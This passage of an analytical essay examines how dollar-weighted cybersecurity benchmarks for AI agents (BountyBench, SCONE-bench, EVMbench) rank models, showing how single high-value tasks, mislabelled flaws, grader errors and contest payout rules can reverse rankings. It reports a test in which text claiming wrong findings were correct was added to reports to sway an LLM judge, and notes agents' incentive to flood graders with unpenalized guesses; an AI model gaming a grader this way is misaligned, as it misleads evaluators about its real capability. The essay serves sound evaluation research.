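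GPT-4.1 came close to earning the same bounty. Its patch for mlflow 0 stopped the attack but passed only 75 tests in a group where the evaluators required 76, so GPT-4.1 earned nothing for the task. One more passed test, which it might have achieved on another run, would have raised its total to $12,041 and put it ahead of Claude 3.7.

A leave-one-out check on all 40 Patch tasks finds five whose removal changes the ranking:

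| Task removed | Fix bounty | Change in the ranking |
|---|---:|---|
| mlflow 0 | $7,621.25 | Custom Claude 3.7 falls from fourth to seventh |
| django 0 | $541.00 | GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 swap fifth and sixth |
| vllm 0 | $375.00 | Codex CLI with o3-high replaces o4-mini in first place |
| lunary 2 | $225.00 | GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 swap fifth and sixth |
| fastapi 0 | $187.50 | GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 swap fifth and sixth |
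| Any other task | $10 to $1,125, or undisclosed | None |

The second most valuable task, mlflow 2, is not among the five. Its fix bounty is $1,125, but seven of the eight agents patched it. Removing it would bring the custom Claude 3.7 agent, which failed it, closer to Claude Code without changing their order.

First place depends on vllm 0, which has only 2.5% of the total value, so an evaluator who looked only at the largest task would miss it. The two Codex agents patched 36 tasks each, 35 of them the same. The o4-mini agent also patched vllm 0, worth $375, while the o3-high agent patched a different flaw worth $105. The o4-mini agent therefore leads by $270, but without vllm 0 the o3-high agent would lead by $105.

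The sorting method shows how many more removals are needed to change the other top places. Claude Code moves into first place if evaluators remove three tasks: vllm 0, gradio 2 and pytorch-lightning 1. Together they are worth $750, or about 5% of the total. Moving the custom Claude 3.7 agent ahead of Claude Code would take nine removals, so the order of third and fourth place is much harder to reverse than the order within the top three.

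### Break-even prices

Removing a task is a drastic change. An evaluator who trusts a task but doubts its price needs to know how wrong the price would have to be. The **break-even price** is the value at which two models tie when all other prices and results stay the same. If only the leader solved task *k*, it is

> *wₖ* − *D*

This is also the amount by which the other model leads on the remaining tasks. If it is negative, the leader stays ahead even when the task is worth nothing.

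For the custom Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1 agents, the break-even price of mlflow 0 is $7,621.25 − $6,865, or $756.25. The same calculation for the other custom agents gives Claude 3.7's place at any price:

| Value of the mlflow 0 fix | Place of custom Claude 3.7 |
|---|---:|
| More than $756.25 | Fourth |
| Between $655.25 and $756.25 | Fifth |
| Between $168.75 and $655.25 | Sixth |
| Less than $168.75 | Seventh |

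Even if the task were worth only a tenth of its actual bounty, about $762, the agent would still be fourth by about $6. Without the task, it would lose that place.

Fix bounties in the same benchmark can differ widely for flaws of similar severity. The flaws behind mlflow 0 and mlflow 2 are in the same software, belong to the same class of weakness and both have the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, yet the fix bounty for mlflow 0 is almost seven times as large. If mlflow 0 had the same $1,125 fix bounty as mlflow 2, Claude 3.7 would keep fourth place. If it had the $225 fix bounty of bentoml 0, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8, Claude 3.7 would be sixth.

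Smaller price changes would reverse other rankings. For the Codex agents, the break-even price of vllm 0 is $105, so its bounty could fall by 72% before the order changed. In Detect, Gemini 2.5 stays ahead of the custom Claude 3.7 agent only while its single find is worth more than $1,025, about 5% below the actual bounty. Removing one task reverses each of the three comparisons, but how far that task's price must fall to reverse the order varies widely.

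### Rankings that do not move

Part of the Patch ranking does not depend on the task prices. Both Codex agents patched every vulnerability that any custom agent patched, plus several that none of them did. Removing tasks or assigning different positive prices therefore could not put a custom agent ahead of either Codex agent. This is stronger evidence for the ranking than the Codex agents' dollar lead, although it still depends on the successes recorded in these runs. Zhang and colleagues report bootstrap intervals for the success rates, but not for the dollar totals.

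The two undisclosed bounties can't change the order of the agents either. One is the fix bounty for parse-url 0, a flaw that all eight agents patched, and the other is the disclosure bounty for fastapi 0, which no agent detected.

Claude Code's lead over the custom agents is almost as secure. It failed only one task that any of them solved, InvokeAI 1, which has a fix bounty of $150. If all other bounties stayed the same, that one would have to exceed $2,727.50, about 18 times its actual value, before the custom Claude 3.7 agent could overtake Claude Code.

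## What happens when the score is the money an agent could steal?

In SCONE-bench, which Xiao and colleagues released in December 2025, a task's value is the money the agent takes in simulation. Its totals are even more concentrated than BountyBench's prices. One contract accounted for about 95% of the best model's total on recent contracts.

### How SCONE-bench works

The benchmark contains 405 smart contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. Xiao and colleagues took the cases from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of past thefts. To keep only thefts that an agent could commit through code, they had three language models judge each case and people review those on which the models disagreed. This removed thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

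For each task, the benchmark restores a private copy of the blockchain to a specified point in its history. The agent gets the contract's source code, information such as its balances, some programming tools and a million units of the chain's own currency. Few attackers have that much money, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent could finance an attack. The agent has an hour to write a script that leaves it with more money than it started with.

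Each model makes eight attempts at each contract, and only the best one counts. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of taking $1 million from a contract on any one attempt. It takes $200,000 per attempt on average, but it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so its expected score is about $832,000. The best of eight is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker could take, since an attacker can also rehearse on a simulated copy, but it overstates what a typical attempt would yield.

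### Success rates beside revenue

Xiao and colleagues tested ten models. A model may have read about older thefts during training, so they also report results for contracts robbed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end. They first used a March 2025 cutoff for Claude Opus 4.5, as Gizmodo reported, and later moved it to June. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* gives the earlier count of 17 contracts out of 34.

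| Contracts | Models | Solved | Success rate | Simulated revenue |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 405 | Ten models combined | 207 | 51% | $550.1 million |
| 34 robbed after 1 March 2025 | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 combined | 19 | 56% | $4.6 million |
| The same 34 | Opus 4.5, as first published | 17 | 50% | $4.5 million |
| 20 robbed after 1 June 2025 | Opus 4.5, as revised | 13 | 65% | $3.7 million |

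The combined rows pool the successes of several models, so no single model earned those totals.

The success rates in the first two rows are similar, but revenue per solved contract averages about $2.7 million on the full set and $242,000 on the recent contracts. The older contracts probably held more money.

The two rows for Opus 4.5 cover different sets of contracts. The later cutoff removed 14 contracts, four of which the model had solved. Its success rate rose by 15 percentage points while its revenue fell by $0.8 million, so the revision could make the model look better or worse depending on which score a reader saw.

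### Two contracts out of 19

Xiao and colleagues report that two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of the $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 took about $3.5 million from FPC, which is 76% of the total if no other model took more. That leaves about 16%, or $0.7 million, for WebKeyDAO. The other 17 contracts together yielded about $370,000. If each contract is weighted by the amount taken from it, the effective number of tasks is about 1.6.

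The total for Opus 4.5 alone is even more concentrated. FPC accounts for $3.5 million of the model's revised total of $3.7 million, or about 95%. The revision removed $0.8 million, probably mostly from WebKeyDAO, which thieves robbed in March 2025 and which therefore isn't among the 20 contracts in the revised set.

Without FPC, Opus 4.5 has about $200,000 from 12 contracts, an average of $17,000 each. Because the published figures are rounded, this total could be anywhere from $100,000 to $300,000. With FPC included, the effective number of tasks is about 1.1, so the dollar total from 13 successes is hardly more precise than a result from one. Removing FPC barely changes the success rate, which falls from 65% to 63%.

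### Skill and the money available

An agent's revenue from a contract depends on how much money is there and how much of it the agent manages to take:

> revenue = most that anyone could take × fraction the agent takes

The first factor is the same for two agents that attack the same contract, so it cancels when we divide one agent's revenue by the other's. On FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, and Opus 4.5 took a fraction about 3.1 times as large as GPT-5's. Xiao and colleagues explain that Opus 4.5 searched for every pool of money affected by the flaw, while a less thorough agent might drain only one.

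Some of the difference may come from the instructions. As Xiao and colleagues describe the task, the agent has to increase its balance by a minimum amount, so it can stop soon after reaching that amount and still have done what it was asked. *CyberChainBench* tells the agent to keep going after its first success until the profit stops growing, so its results are better evidence of how much an agent can take.

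Opus 4.5 took $2.4 million more than GPT-5 from FPC, and that difference makes up almost two-thirds of Opus 4.5's total on the 20 contracts. The advantage is real, but its dollar value depends on how much can be stolen from the contract. If Opus 4.5 had taken $10,000 from a smaller contract, also 3.1 times as much as GPT-5, the difference would have been about $6,800. The *CyberChainBench* formula divides profit by a reference profit. If the reference for FPC were $3.5 million, Opus 4.5 would score 1 and GPT-5 would score 0.32. They would get the same scores on a small contract if they took the same fractions of its reference profit.

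The amount of money in a contract can also change while its code stays the same. Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One was worth about $2,500 during the October 2025 test but would have been worth almost $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money.

Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, so the two flaws would have earned an attacker $218 after costs. At the June value, the same work would have earned about $16,700, though the agent would have been no better at finding the flaw.

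### Are richer contracts harder to rob?

A dollar total would be a better measure of skill if the contracts with more money were also harder to exploit. Xiao and colleagues looked for signs of this in 48 contracts that thieves robbed after the start of 2025. They calculated how the money lost correlated with each contract's length, number of logical branches, nesting depth, dependence on other code and other features. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

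The correlations between complexity and losses ranged from −0.02 to −0.10. Even at −0.10, complexity accounts for only 1% of the variation in losses. The time between a contract's deployment and the theft was also only weakly correlated with losses, at 0.195 in the raw data and −0.042 when both quantities were on logarithmic scales.

With only 48 contracts, the data make a strong relationship unlikely but don't rule out a weak one. Under the usual assumptions, a measured correlation of −0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.37 to 0.19. Those assumptions are a poor fit for heavy-tailed losses because one extreme value can dominate the correlation.

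One of the extreme values is also doubtful. Xiao and colleagues cite Hegic Options, with a loss of $104 million, as an example of an enormous theft from a simple contract. Verichains' *Hegic Options Protocol* puts the loss from the February 2025 attack at about $80,000. Immunefi's *Crypto Losses February 2025 Report* (2025) lists major losses down to $400,000 and doesn't include Hegic, which fits the smaller figure. Correcting this value could change the correlations, but it's hard to know in which direction without the other 47 values.

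Complex code isn't always hard for an agent to exploit, either. A more direct test would compare the money in each contract with the share of attempts that succeeded on it. Still, the existing correlations make it difficult to defend a dollar total as a measure of difficulty.

### The case for counting dollars

Xiao and colleagues prefer revenue to the success rate, though they admit that revenue is imperfect because a few outliers dominate it. Their main reason is that attackers care about the money they can take, not the number or difficulty of the flaws. They add that dollars are easier to explain to policymakers and the public, and that a success rate ignores how much an agent profits from a flaw, as on FPC. Smart contracts also let them measure losses directly, whereas pricing a flaw in ordinary software requires guesses about its users and the cost of repairs.

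There is a good argument for reporting how much money was at risk in these particular contracts. Agents took $4.6 million in simulation, even if most of it came from one contract. Xiao and colleagues call the figure a lower bound on the economic harm such agents could cause, and that claim doesn't require the contracts to be typical.

The argument is weaker when readers use the total to compare models or to predict what agents could steal elsewhere. Attackers care about money, but the amount they could steal next month depends on which contracts turn out to be vulnerable. In November 2025, for example, a thief took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service. One success of that size would have been worth about 26 times as much as all 19 solved contracts combined.

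Xiao and colleagues themselves use the success rate to support one of their broadest claims, that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. The dollar total can't support that claim, because two successes would have produced 92% of the money.

### Did revenue double every 1.3 months?

For SCONE-bench's best-known result, Xiao and colleagues plotted each model's revenue from contracts robbed after the model's cutoff against its release date. They found that revenue had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. In that year, total revenue grew 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million, while the share of contracts solved grew from 2% to 56%.

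Two per cent of 34 contracts is less than one, so the $5,000 probably came from a single success. If so, the 920-fold increase in revenue combines a 19-fold increase in the number of solved contracts with an increase of about 48-fold in the average revenue from each. More than half of the doublings therefore came from taking more money per success. This was partly because agents extracted more of the available money, as on FPC, and partly because they solved contracts that happened to hold more.

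A rough calculation shows how much the growth trend depends on FPC. It starts at $5,000, ends at different versions of the Opus 4.5 total, and assumes steady growth over 12 months. The calculation only tests sensitivity, because the published trend also uses the other models.

| Contracts counted for Opus 4.5 | Final revenue | Growth from $5,000 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 34 robbed after 1 March | $4.5 million | 900-fold | 1.2 months |
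| 20 robbed after 1 June | $3.7 million | 740-fold | 1.3 months |
| The same 20 without FPC | $0.2 million | 40-fold | 2.3 months |

Without FPC, the doubling time is almost twice as long. Growth is still very fast, at 40-fold in a year, but 1.3 months is too precise an estimate for a trend that one contract can change this much. The 90% band on the published chart doesn't show this sensitivity because it comes from resampling the models' totals, not the contracts.

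The chart also compares Opus 4.5 on 20 contracts with the other models on 34. This hardly affects the comparison, as the first two rows of the table show, but it could easily have made a large difference. If thieves had robbed FPC in May instead of after 1 June, the later cutoff would have excluded it, and the chart would have shown about $0.2 million for Opus 4.5 with no change in its abilities.

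### Claude Mythos Preview on 12 contracts

Anthropic researchers returned to the benchmark in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They used 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, later than the cutoffs of all the models they tested. Every model was therefore tested on the same contracts, unlike in the earlier chart, though there were fewer tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, solved all 12 and took $35 million. The next model took about $20 million.

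Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to Mythos Preview being the only model to solve every task. Only Mythos Preview solved Makina, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model to solve Truebit. The real thefts give some idea of how much these two contracts were worth. The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026) puts the Truebit theft at $26.44 million, and CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* puts the Makina theft at about $4.13 million.

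If Mythos Preview took the same amounts as the real thieves, Truebit would account for about 76% of its total, and the effective number of tasks would be about 1.7. The ten contracts other than Truebit and Makina would together add only about $4.4 million. A model with a total of $20 million would almost certainly have solved Truebit too, which suggests that Opus 4.7 did.

On the same assumption, Makina explains only about $4 million of the $15 million gap. Most of the rest would have to come from Opus 4.7 taking less money from Truebit, even though both models solved it. This reading is tentative because simulated and real takings can differ, but it suggests that the number of solved contracts explains less of the gap than Cheng and colleagues suppose. Differences in takings from the same contract also give dollar scores an advantage on easy benchmarks, because two models that solve every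 task have equal success rates but can still differ in revenue.

Cheng and colleagues report that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. They give 1.1 months for earlier models and attribute that figure to the original post, though the post's headline figure was 1.3. Over a year, revenue would grow about 600-fold if it doubled every 1.3 months, 1,900-fold at 1.1 months and 145,000-fold at 0.7 months.

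Truebit also affects this trend. Without it, and again using the real loss, Mythos Preview's total would fall to about $8.6 million, roughly a quarter of the actual figure. That drop equals two doublings, or 1.4 months of growth at the reported rate.

Cheng and colleagues observe that the growth has not yet plateaued, but it can't continue for long on these 12 contracts. Mythos Preview has already solved them all, so a later model can increase the total only by taking more money from the same contracts. If the growth continued at the same rate for another year, a model would have to take about $5 trillion from them.

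The evidence that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models doesn't depend on these dollar totals. Cheng and colleagues also report results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities that counts every task equally. Mythos Preview solved 157 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15, so no single task could account for much of the difference.

Later assessments have given the dollar score less attention. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The card's summary names four cyber evaluations and doesn't mention SCONE-bench, although it doesn't present the list as complete.

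Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) includes SCONE-bench in an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, but it replaces revenue with the share of contracts solved in eight attempts. This prevents a rich contract from dominating the score, but it doesn't make the sets of contracts comparable. Epoch AI took most models' success rates from all 405 contracts and Mythos Preview's 100% from the 12 newer ones. Even if those 12 were a random sample of similar tasks, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of solving them all.

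## What if a high-value task is mislabelled, misgraded or mispriced?

A benchmark may list a security flaw that doesn't exist, credit a failed answer, reject a good one, or assign a task the wrong price. The damage from any of these errors depends on how much the task is worth.

### Errors scale with the task's value

On a benchmark of 40 equally weighted tasks, one grading error moves a model's score by 2.5 percentage points. If one task holds half the value, an error on it moves the model's weighted share by 50 points. In the invented benchmark, Model B has a weighted share of 71% because the grader credited it with solving the $15,000 task. If that credit was a mistake, B's true share is 21%, while its unweighted success rate falls only from 42.5% to 40%.

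Deleting an invalid task has a different effect because it also removes the task's value from the denominator. Suppose the evaluators discover that the $15,000 flaw never existed and remove the task. Model B's weighted score falls from 71% to 43%, while that of Model A, which never solved the task, rises from 36% to 72%. Neither model's unweighted score changes by more than two points.

A wrong label can also favour the worse model. If the list of known flaws includes one that isn't real, an agent that reports it earns the task's full value, while an agent that reads the code correctly and reports nothing earns nothing.

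### EVMbench and its award score

EVMbench, which OpenAI and Paradigm released in February 2026, has had problems with both labels and grading. In Detect mode, OpenAI scores an agent's audit reports by recall, the unweighted share of known flaws that the agent found. It also adds up the audit rewards attached to those flaws, which gives a weighted total.

Recall and reward score could easily rank agents differently. OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stop after finding a single flaw. The benchmark has about three known flaws per audit, so an agent that always stopped after one would have a recall of roughly a third. Its reward score could be much higher or lower than that, depending on whether it tended to find high-value flaws first.

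OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the rewards or any model's reward total, so readers can't tell from it whether models rank differently on the two Detect scores. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, which repeats the Detect tests with more agents, reports only recall.

### The corrected figures

The benchmark's size and headline results have changed since its release. The launch figures below come from TechInformed, and the revised figures come from OpenAI's page.

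| | At launch | Revised |
|---|---:|---:|
| Known flaws | 120 | 117 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Exploit score | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5, Exploit score | 31.9% | 33.3% |

Removing one flaw that GPT-5.3-Codex always exploited and GPT-5 never did would explain why the correction lowered the first model's score and raised the second's. At launch, Exploit mode had 24 flaws worth one point each, so the original scores correspond to about 17.33 points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 7.67 for GPT-5. With 23 flaws, the revised scores correspond to about 16.33 and 7.67. The thirds of a point suggest that OpenAI averaged three runs per model, although Exploit mode's partial credit could also produce them.

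This correction was small because the flaws were weighted equally. If the deleted flaw had held half the value and the other 23 had shared the rest equally, deleting it would have lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 85.5% to 71.0% and raised GPT-5's from 16.7% to 33.3%. The gap between them would have shrunk from 69 points to 38, whereas with equal weights it shrank from 40 to 38.

Both versions of the benchmark are still in use. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), the company's late-April report on its own auditing tool, gives a recall of 67% on 120 flaws. The tool's recall on the 117 flaws in the newer version would be between about 66% and 69%, depending on how many of the three deleted flaws it found. A similarly narrow range can't be calculated for a reward score without knowing the rewards for the deleted flaws.

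### Four disputed flaws

OpenAI's page gives no reason for the change. One possible cause is a review by OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart contract auditing company. On 2 March, the company argued that at least four flaws EVMbench labels as high severity can't be exploited.

The objections are specific:

- One alleged flaw lets a user withdraw repeatedly from a pool before the contract updates its records. OpenZeppelin replies that each withdrawal still reduces the user's balance, so taking too much cancels the whole transaction.
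- Another lets someone reuse a signed payment voucher on a different network. The signature already identifies the network, according to OpenZeppelin, so the voucher is invalid elsewhere.
- A third depends on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to a huge number. The contract's version of its programming language stops the transaction when that happens.
- The last lets a user cancel the same order twice for a double refund. The first cancellation erases information that the second one needs.

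OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in showing that benchmarks need expert auditors, and it was preparing its own AI security tools. But its objections concern how particular lines of code behave, so other engineers can check them without trusting the company.

The benchmark's builders had described some checks. In Paradigm's launch statement, *EVMbench*, Yukseloglu (2026) explains that each task comes with an "answer key" to verify that it is solvable. OpenAI says it ensured that the flaws in Patch mode were exploitable. Neither statement addresses the four objections, and OpenAI's page doesn't mention the review.

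The timing suggests that the review may have prompted the correction, but the connection is unproven. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, written in March, quotes some results that fit 24 Exploit flaws and others that fit 23, so the revised figures probably existed within weeks of the review. But OpenZeppelin disputed four flaws, and OpenAI's count fell by three. GPT-5.3-Codex had also successfully exploited the flaw that was apparently removed from Exploit mode, so if OpenZeppelin is right about its four and the grader worked properly, the removed flaw was not one of them.

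Neither company states the rewards for the four disputed flaws. All of them come from audits of Tempo, a payments blockchain. OpenAI says the Tempo tasks were added from that project's own auditing process, separate from the contests that supplied most of the benchmark, so the flaws may never have had a contest reward. If EVMbench assigns them no reward, the errors affect recall but not the reward score. If it assigns them large rewards, the reward score could be much less reliable than recall.

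OpenZeppelin claims that four errors are enough to reorder a leaderboard. The Detect results in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* allow a rough test for recall. Ten of its 26 agent configurations found between 31 and 35 of the 120 flaws, so four errors could erase any gap among those ten. They couldn't change first place, because Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 and the next configuration found 45. But if agents were ranked by reward, even a 12-flaw lead could disappear if one disputed flaw were worth enough.

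OpenZeppelin reviewed only part of the benchmark, so there may be more errors. It concentrated on audits from after August 2025 because models could have been trained on the older reports. This could cause another kind of error, since a model that reproduces a published flaw from its training data gets the same credit as one that discovers it. If the flaw carries a large reward, reproducing it could be worth more than finding dozens of flaws with smaller rewards.

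### Mistakes by the grader

Even when the list of flaws is correct, scores depend on a reliable grader, which in Detect mode is GPT-5. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou) tested this judge and two newer models on altered versions of the correct reports. Some versions changed small details but still identified the flaw. Others described the wrong flaw, and a third group added text claiming that the wrong findings were correct.

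| Judge | Valid findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted with the added claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 120 of 120 | 3 of 120 | 4 of 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | 120 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 120 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

These error rates are low, and the one wrong finding that all three judges accepted seems to have been a poorly constructed test case. However, GPT-5 wrote the altered reports itself. Real agents may describe flaws more vaguely, which would make their reports harder to judge.

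We can estimate how much a low error rate matters when the weights are unequal. Suppose an agent finds nothing, and the judge wrongly credits each flaw with probability *e*, independently of the others. On average, the agent gets a weighted share of *e* however the weights are distributed. The standard deviation, which measures how far the share typically strays from that average, does depend on them:

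> standard deviation = √(*e*(1 − *e*) / *N*)

Here *N* is the effective number of tasks. If *e* is 2.5%, GPT-5's rate in the test, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points for 40 equally weighted tasks and 8 points for the invented benchmark. The weighted score is usually off by less than 8 points, because most mistakes fall on $200 or $1,000 tasks. But there is a 2.5% chance that the judge wrongly credits the agent with half the benchmark's value.

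Even a more accurate judge would give an agent no credit for discovering a new flaw, because it checks reports only against flaws that human auditors found. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell such a discovery from a false alarm. Agents also aren't penalized for false reports, so they have a reason to report every suspicion, especially if one correct guess could earn a large reward.

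The other modes use automatic checks instead of this judge, but those checks can have harsh thresholds, as with the BountyBench patch that failed by a single test.

### Did the rankings hold when others repeated the tests?

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* keeps the original 120 flaws and grading methods but tests 26 agent configurations instead of 14. It adds newer models and varies the software that connects each model to its tools. The original evaluation generally ran each model in its developer's own software, so it couldn't separate the model's effect from the software's.

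The best Detect score rose only slightly, from 45.6% in the original to 47.5%. The Exploit ranking changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%, while GPT-5.3-Codex, which led the original with 72.2%, scored at most 49.7%.

The agent software explains some of the variation in Detect. Peng and colleagues made six comparisons of the same model in different software, and in five of them the model scored 1.7 to 5 points higher with OpenCode, an open-source program, than with the developer's software. Five points is six flaws out of 120, enough to move a configuration several places in the ranking. The reasoning setting also affected scores in Exploit mode, where GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% when set to reason briefly and 16.7% at the next higher setting.

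Most of these results come from a single run and have no confidence intervals. Peng and colleagues also accessed the models through an intermediary, which they acknowledge may not always have served the versions it advertised. It's therefore hard to attribute a change in rank to any one cause.

They also tested eight configurations on 22 real incidents from after mid-February 2026, which the models couldn't have seen in training. GLM-5 was next to last both times, 25th out of 26 and then 7th out of 8, but they cite its move from 25th to 7th as evidence that the rankings shifted substantially. Ranking the same eight configurations on each set gives a fairer comparison. The GPT-5.3-Codex rows use its EVMbench results in OpenAI's own software.

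| Configuration | EVMbench flaws found (of 120) | Place | Recent incidents detected | Place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 | 1 | 13 of 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 45 | 2 | 6 of 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 3 | 11 of 20 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 33 | 4 | 12 of 22 | 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra-high effort | 30 | 5 | 11 of 22 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 27 | 6 | 13 of 22 | 2 |
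| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 26 | 7 | 10 of 22 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 25 | 8 | 9 of 21 | 7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from second to last, and the high-effort version of GPT-5.3-Codex rose from sixth to second. The other six kept the same relative order. The ranking is more stable than Peng and colleagues suggest, although many of the gaps between models are only one or two incidents.

The denominators differ because some incidents went ungraded after timeouts or other failures. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 of its 20 graded incidents. If it had missed both of its ungraded incidents, it would have tied for first place with the high-effort GPT-5.3-Codex.

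Five agents attempted all 22 incidents and none carried out a profitable theft, so the incidents produced no Exploit ranking. The conditions were stricter than in EVMbench, and the models date from early 2026 or before. Claude Mythos Preview later solved all 12 of the 2026 thefts in Cheng and colleagues' test, so the earlier failures reflect those agents and that setup.

### Severity systems disagree

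A benchmark with perfect labels and grading can still assign the wrong weights. The weights could come from severity ratings, which many organisations already use, but the established systems often disagree about which flaws matter most. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four of them to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems had very low correlation with each other and disagreed about which vulnerabilities to rank highest.

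Part of the explanation is that the systems measure different things:

| System | What it produces |
|---|---|
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10 |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | One of four labels for how urgently to act |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The probability that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days |
| Exploitability Index | A score from 0 to 10 for how likely exploitation is, based on the flaw's description and the product's history |

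A flaw can be severe but hard to exploit, so a high CVSS score and a low EPSS probability don't necessarily contradict each other. But an evaluator's choice of which one to weight tasks by could decide the result. Two flaws with the same CVSS score might have EPSS probabilities of 90% and 1%, so weighting by EPSS would make one worth 90 times as much as the other. EPSS probabilities also change daily, so the same successes could produce a different weighted total the next day.

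EPSS isn't clearly a better guide to real danger either. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of vulnerabilities later confirmed to have been exploited had ever had an EPSS probability above 50% beforehand. CVSS tended to give these vulnerabilities higher scores. These systems disagree about which vulnerabilities belong at the top of the list, which matters more in a weighted benchmark than disagreement about minor flaws because most of the weight is at the top.

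### Contest awards depend on who else found the bug

Audit awards are actual payments, but the way contests calculate them makes them poor measures of a flaw's importance. Under the basic rule in Code4rena's *Historical info*, each finding earns shares, and the prize pool is divided in proportion to those shares. The same flaw therefore earns more in a contest with a larger pool or fewer other findings.

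The number of people who found the flaw matters too. Cyfrin's *How Payouts Work*, from another contest platform, gives each of *n* people who report the same high-severity flaw

> 5 × 0.9^(*n* − 1) / *n*

shares. The division splits the award among the finders, and the 0.9 factor shrinks the amount they split.

| People who found the flaw | Shares for each person | Shares for all of them |
|---:|---:|---:|
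| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 3.65 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.94 |

Under Cyfrin's formula, a medium-severity flaw found by one person earns 1 share, which is more than each of four finders earns for a high-severity flaw. Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* describes a similar system, with 10 points for a unique high-severity finding and 2.7 each for three people who report the same one. Code4rena says its scoring is meant to reward unique findings and stop people from profiting by submitting under several names. With Cyfrin's formula, someone who filed one high-severity flaw under three names would earn 4.05 shares in total instead of 5.

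A flaw's price can depend on which other flaws people report, even when only one person finds it. In Cyfrin's worked example, a $30,000 pool covers three high-severity flaws and two medium ones, although the table lists three medium ones. The shares in the table add up to 16.76, so a high-severity flaw with one finder is worth about $8,950. If nobody had reported the other high-severity flaw with one finder, the first would have been worth about $12,755.

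Human judgement also affects the award. According to Code4rena's *Awarding process*, the award depends partly on a finding's risk level, validity and rank, and sometimes on whether it only partly duplicates another finding. The platform also warns that fixes to its software may slightly change how it calculates awards over time.

Using these awards as weights is still defensible. They fall as more people find a flaw, so they give extra weight to flaws that human auditors tend to miss, as a measure of skill arguably should. The amount of money in a hacked smart contract doesn't show how hard the flaw was to find. But the number of finders also depends on how many auditors entered the contest and where they happened to look, and a flaw that is hard for people to find may be easy for an agent.

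An evaluator who uses contest awards must also decide whether a task's value is the payment to one finder or the combined payment to all of them. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which EVMbench uses. In the invented benchmark, this choice could determine the winner. Suppose the $15,000 task is a high-severity flaw that only one person found. If two more people had found it, and the value of a share and all other prices stayed the same, the combined payment under Cyfrin's formula would fall to $12,150, and Model B would still lead comfortably. The payment to each finder would fall to $4,050, which is below the break-even price of $4,400, so Model A would win by $350.

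## How uncertain is a weighted total?

Even when a benchmark's labels, grades and prices are correct, a model's total can change between runs because the model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. This is **run-to-run variation**. The total also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes, and other tasks of the same kind would have produced a different score. This is **task-sampling error**.

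*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the paper, notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set.

Only run-to-run variation affects a claim about how much money an agent could take from 20 particular contracts. A claim that one model is better than another at attacking contracts in general is also affected by which contracts were chosen. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that most benchmarks support claims of the general kind. The exception is problems that matter in themselves, such as famous open questions in mathematics, where a single solution is enough. Wang's reasoning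 depends on success being almost impossible beforehand, so a security task isn't an exception just because it is very valuable, since a high price doesn't make a task hard.

### Running the same tasks again

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a model solves task *i* in one run. The result is 1 with probability *pᵢ* and 0 otherwise, so its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Multiplying the result by the task's value multiplies the variance by the value squared. If the results on different tasks are independent, their variances add up:

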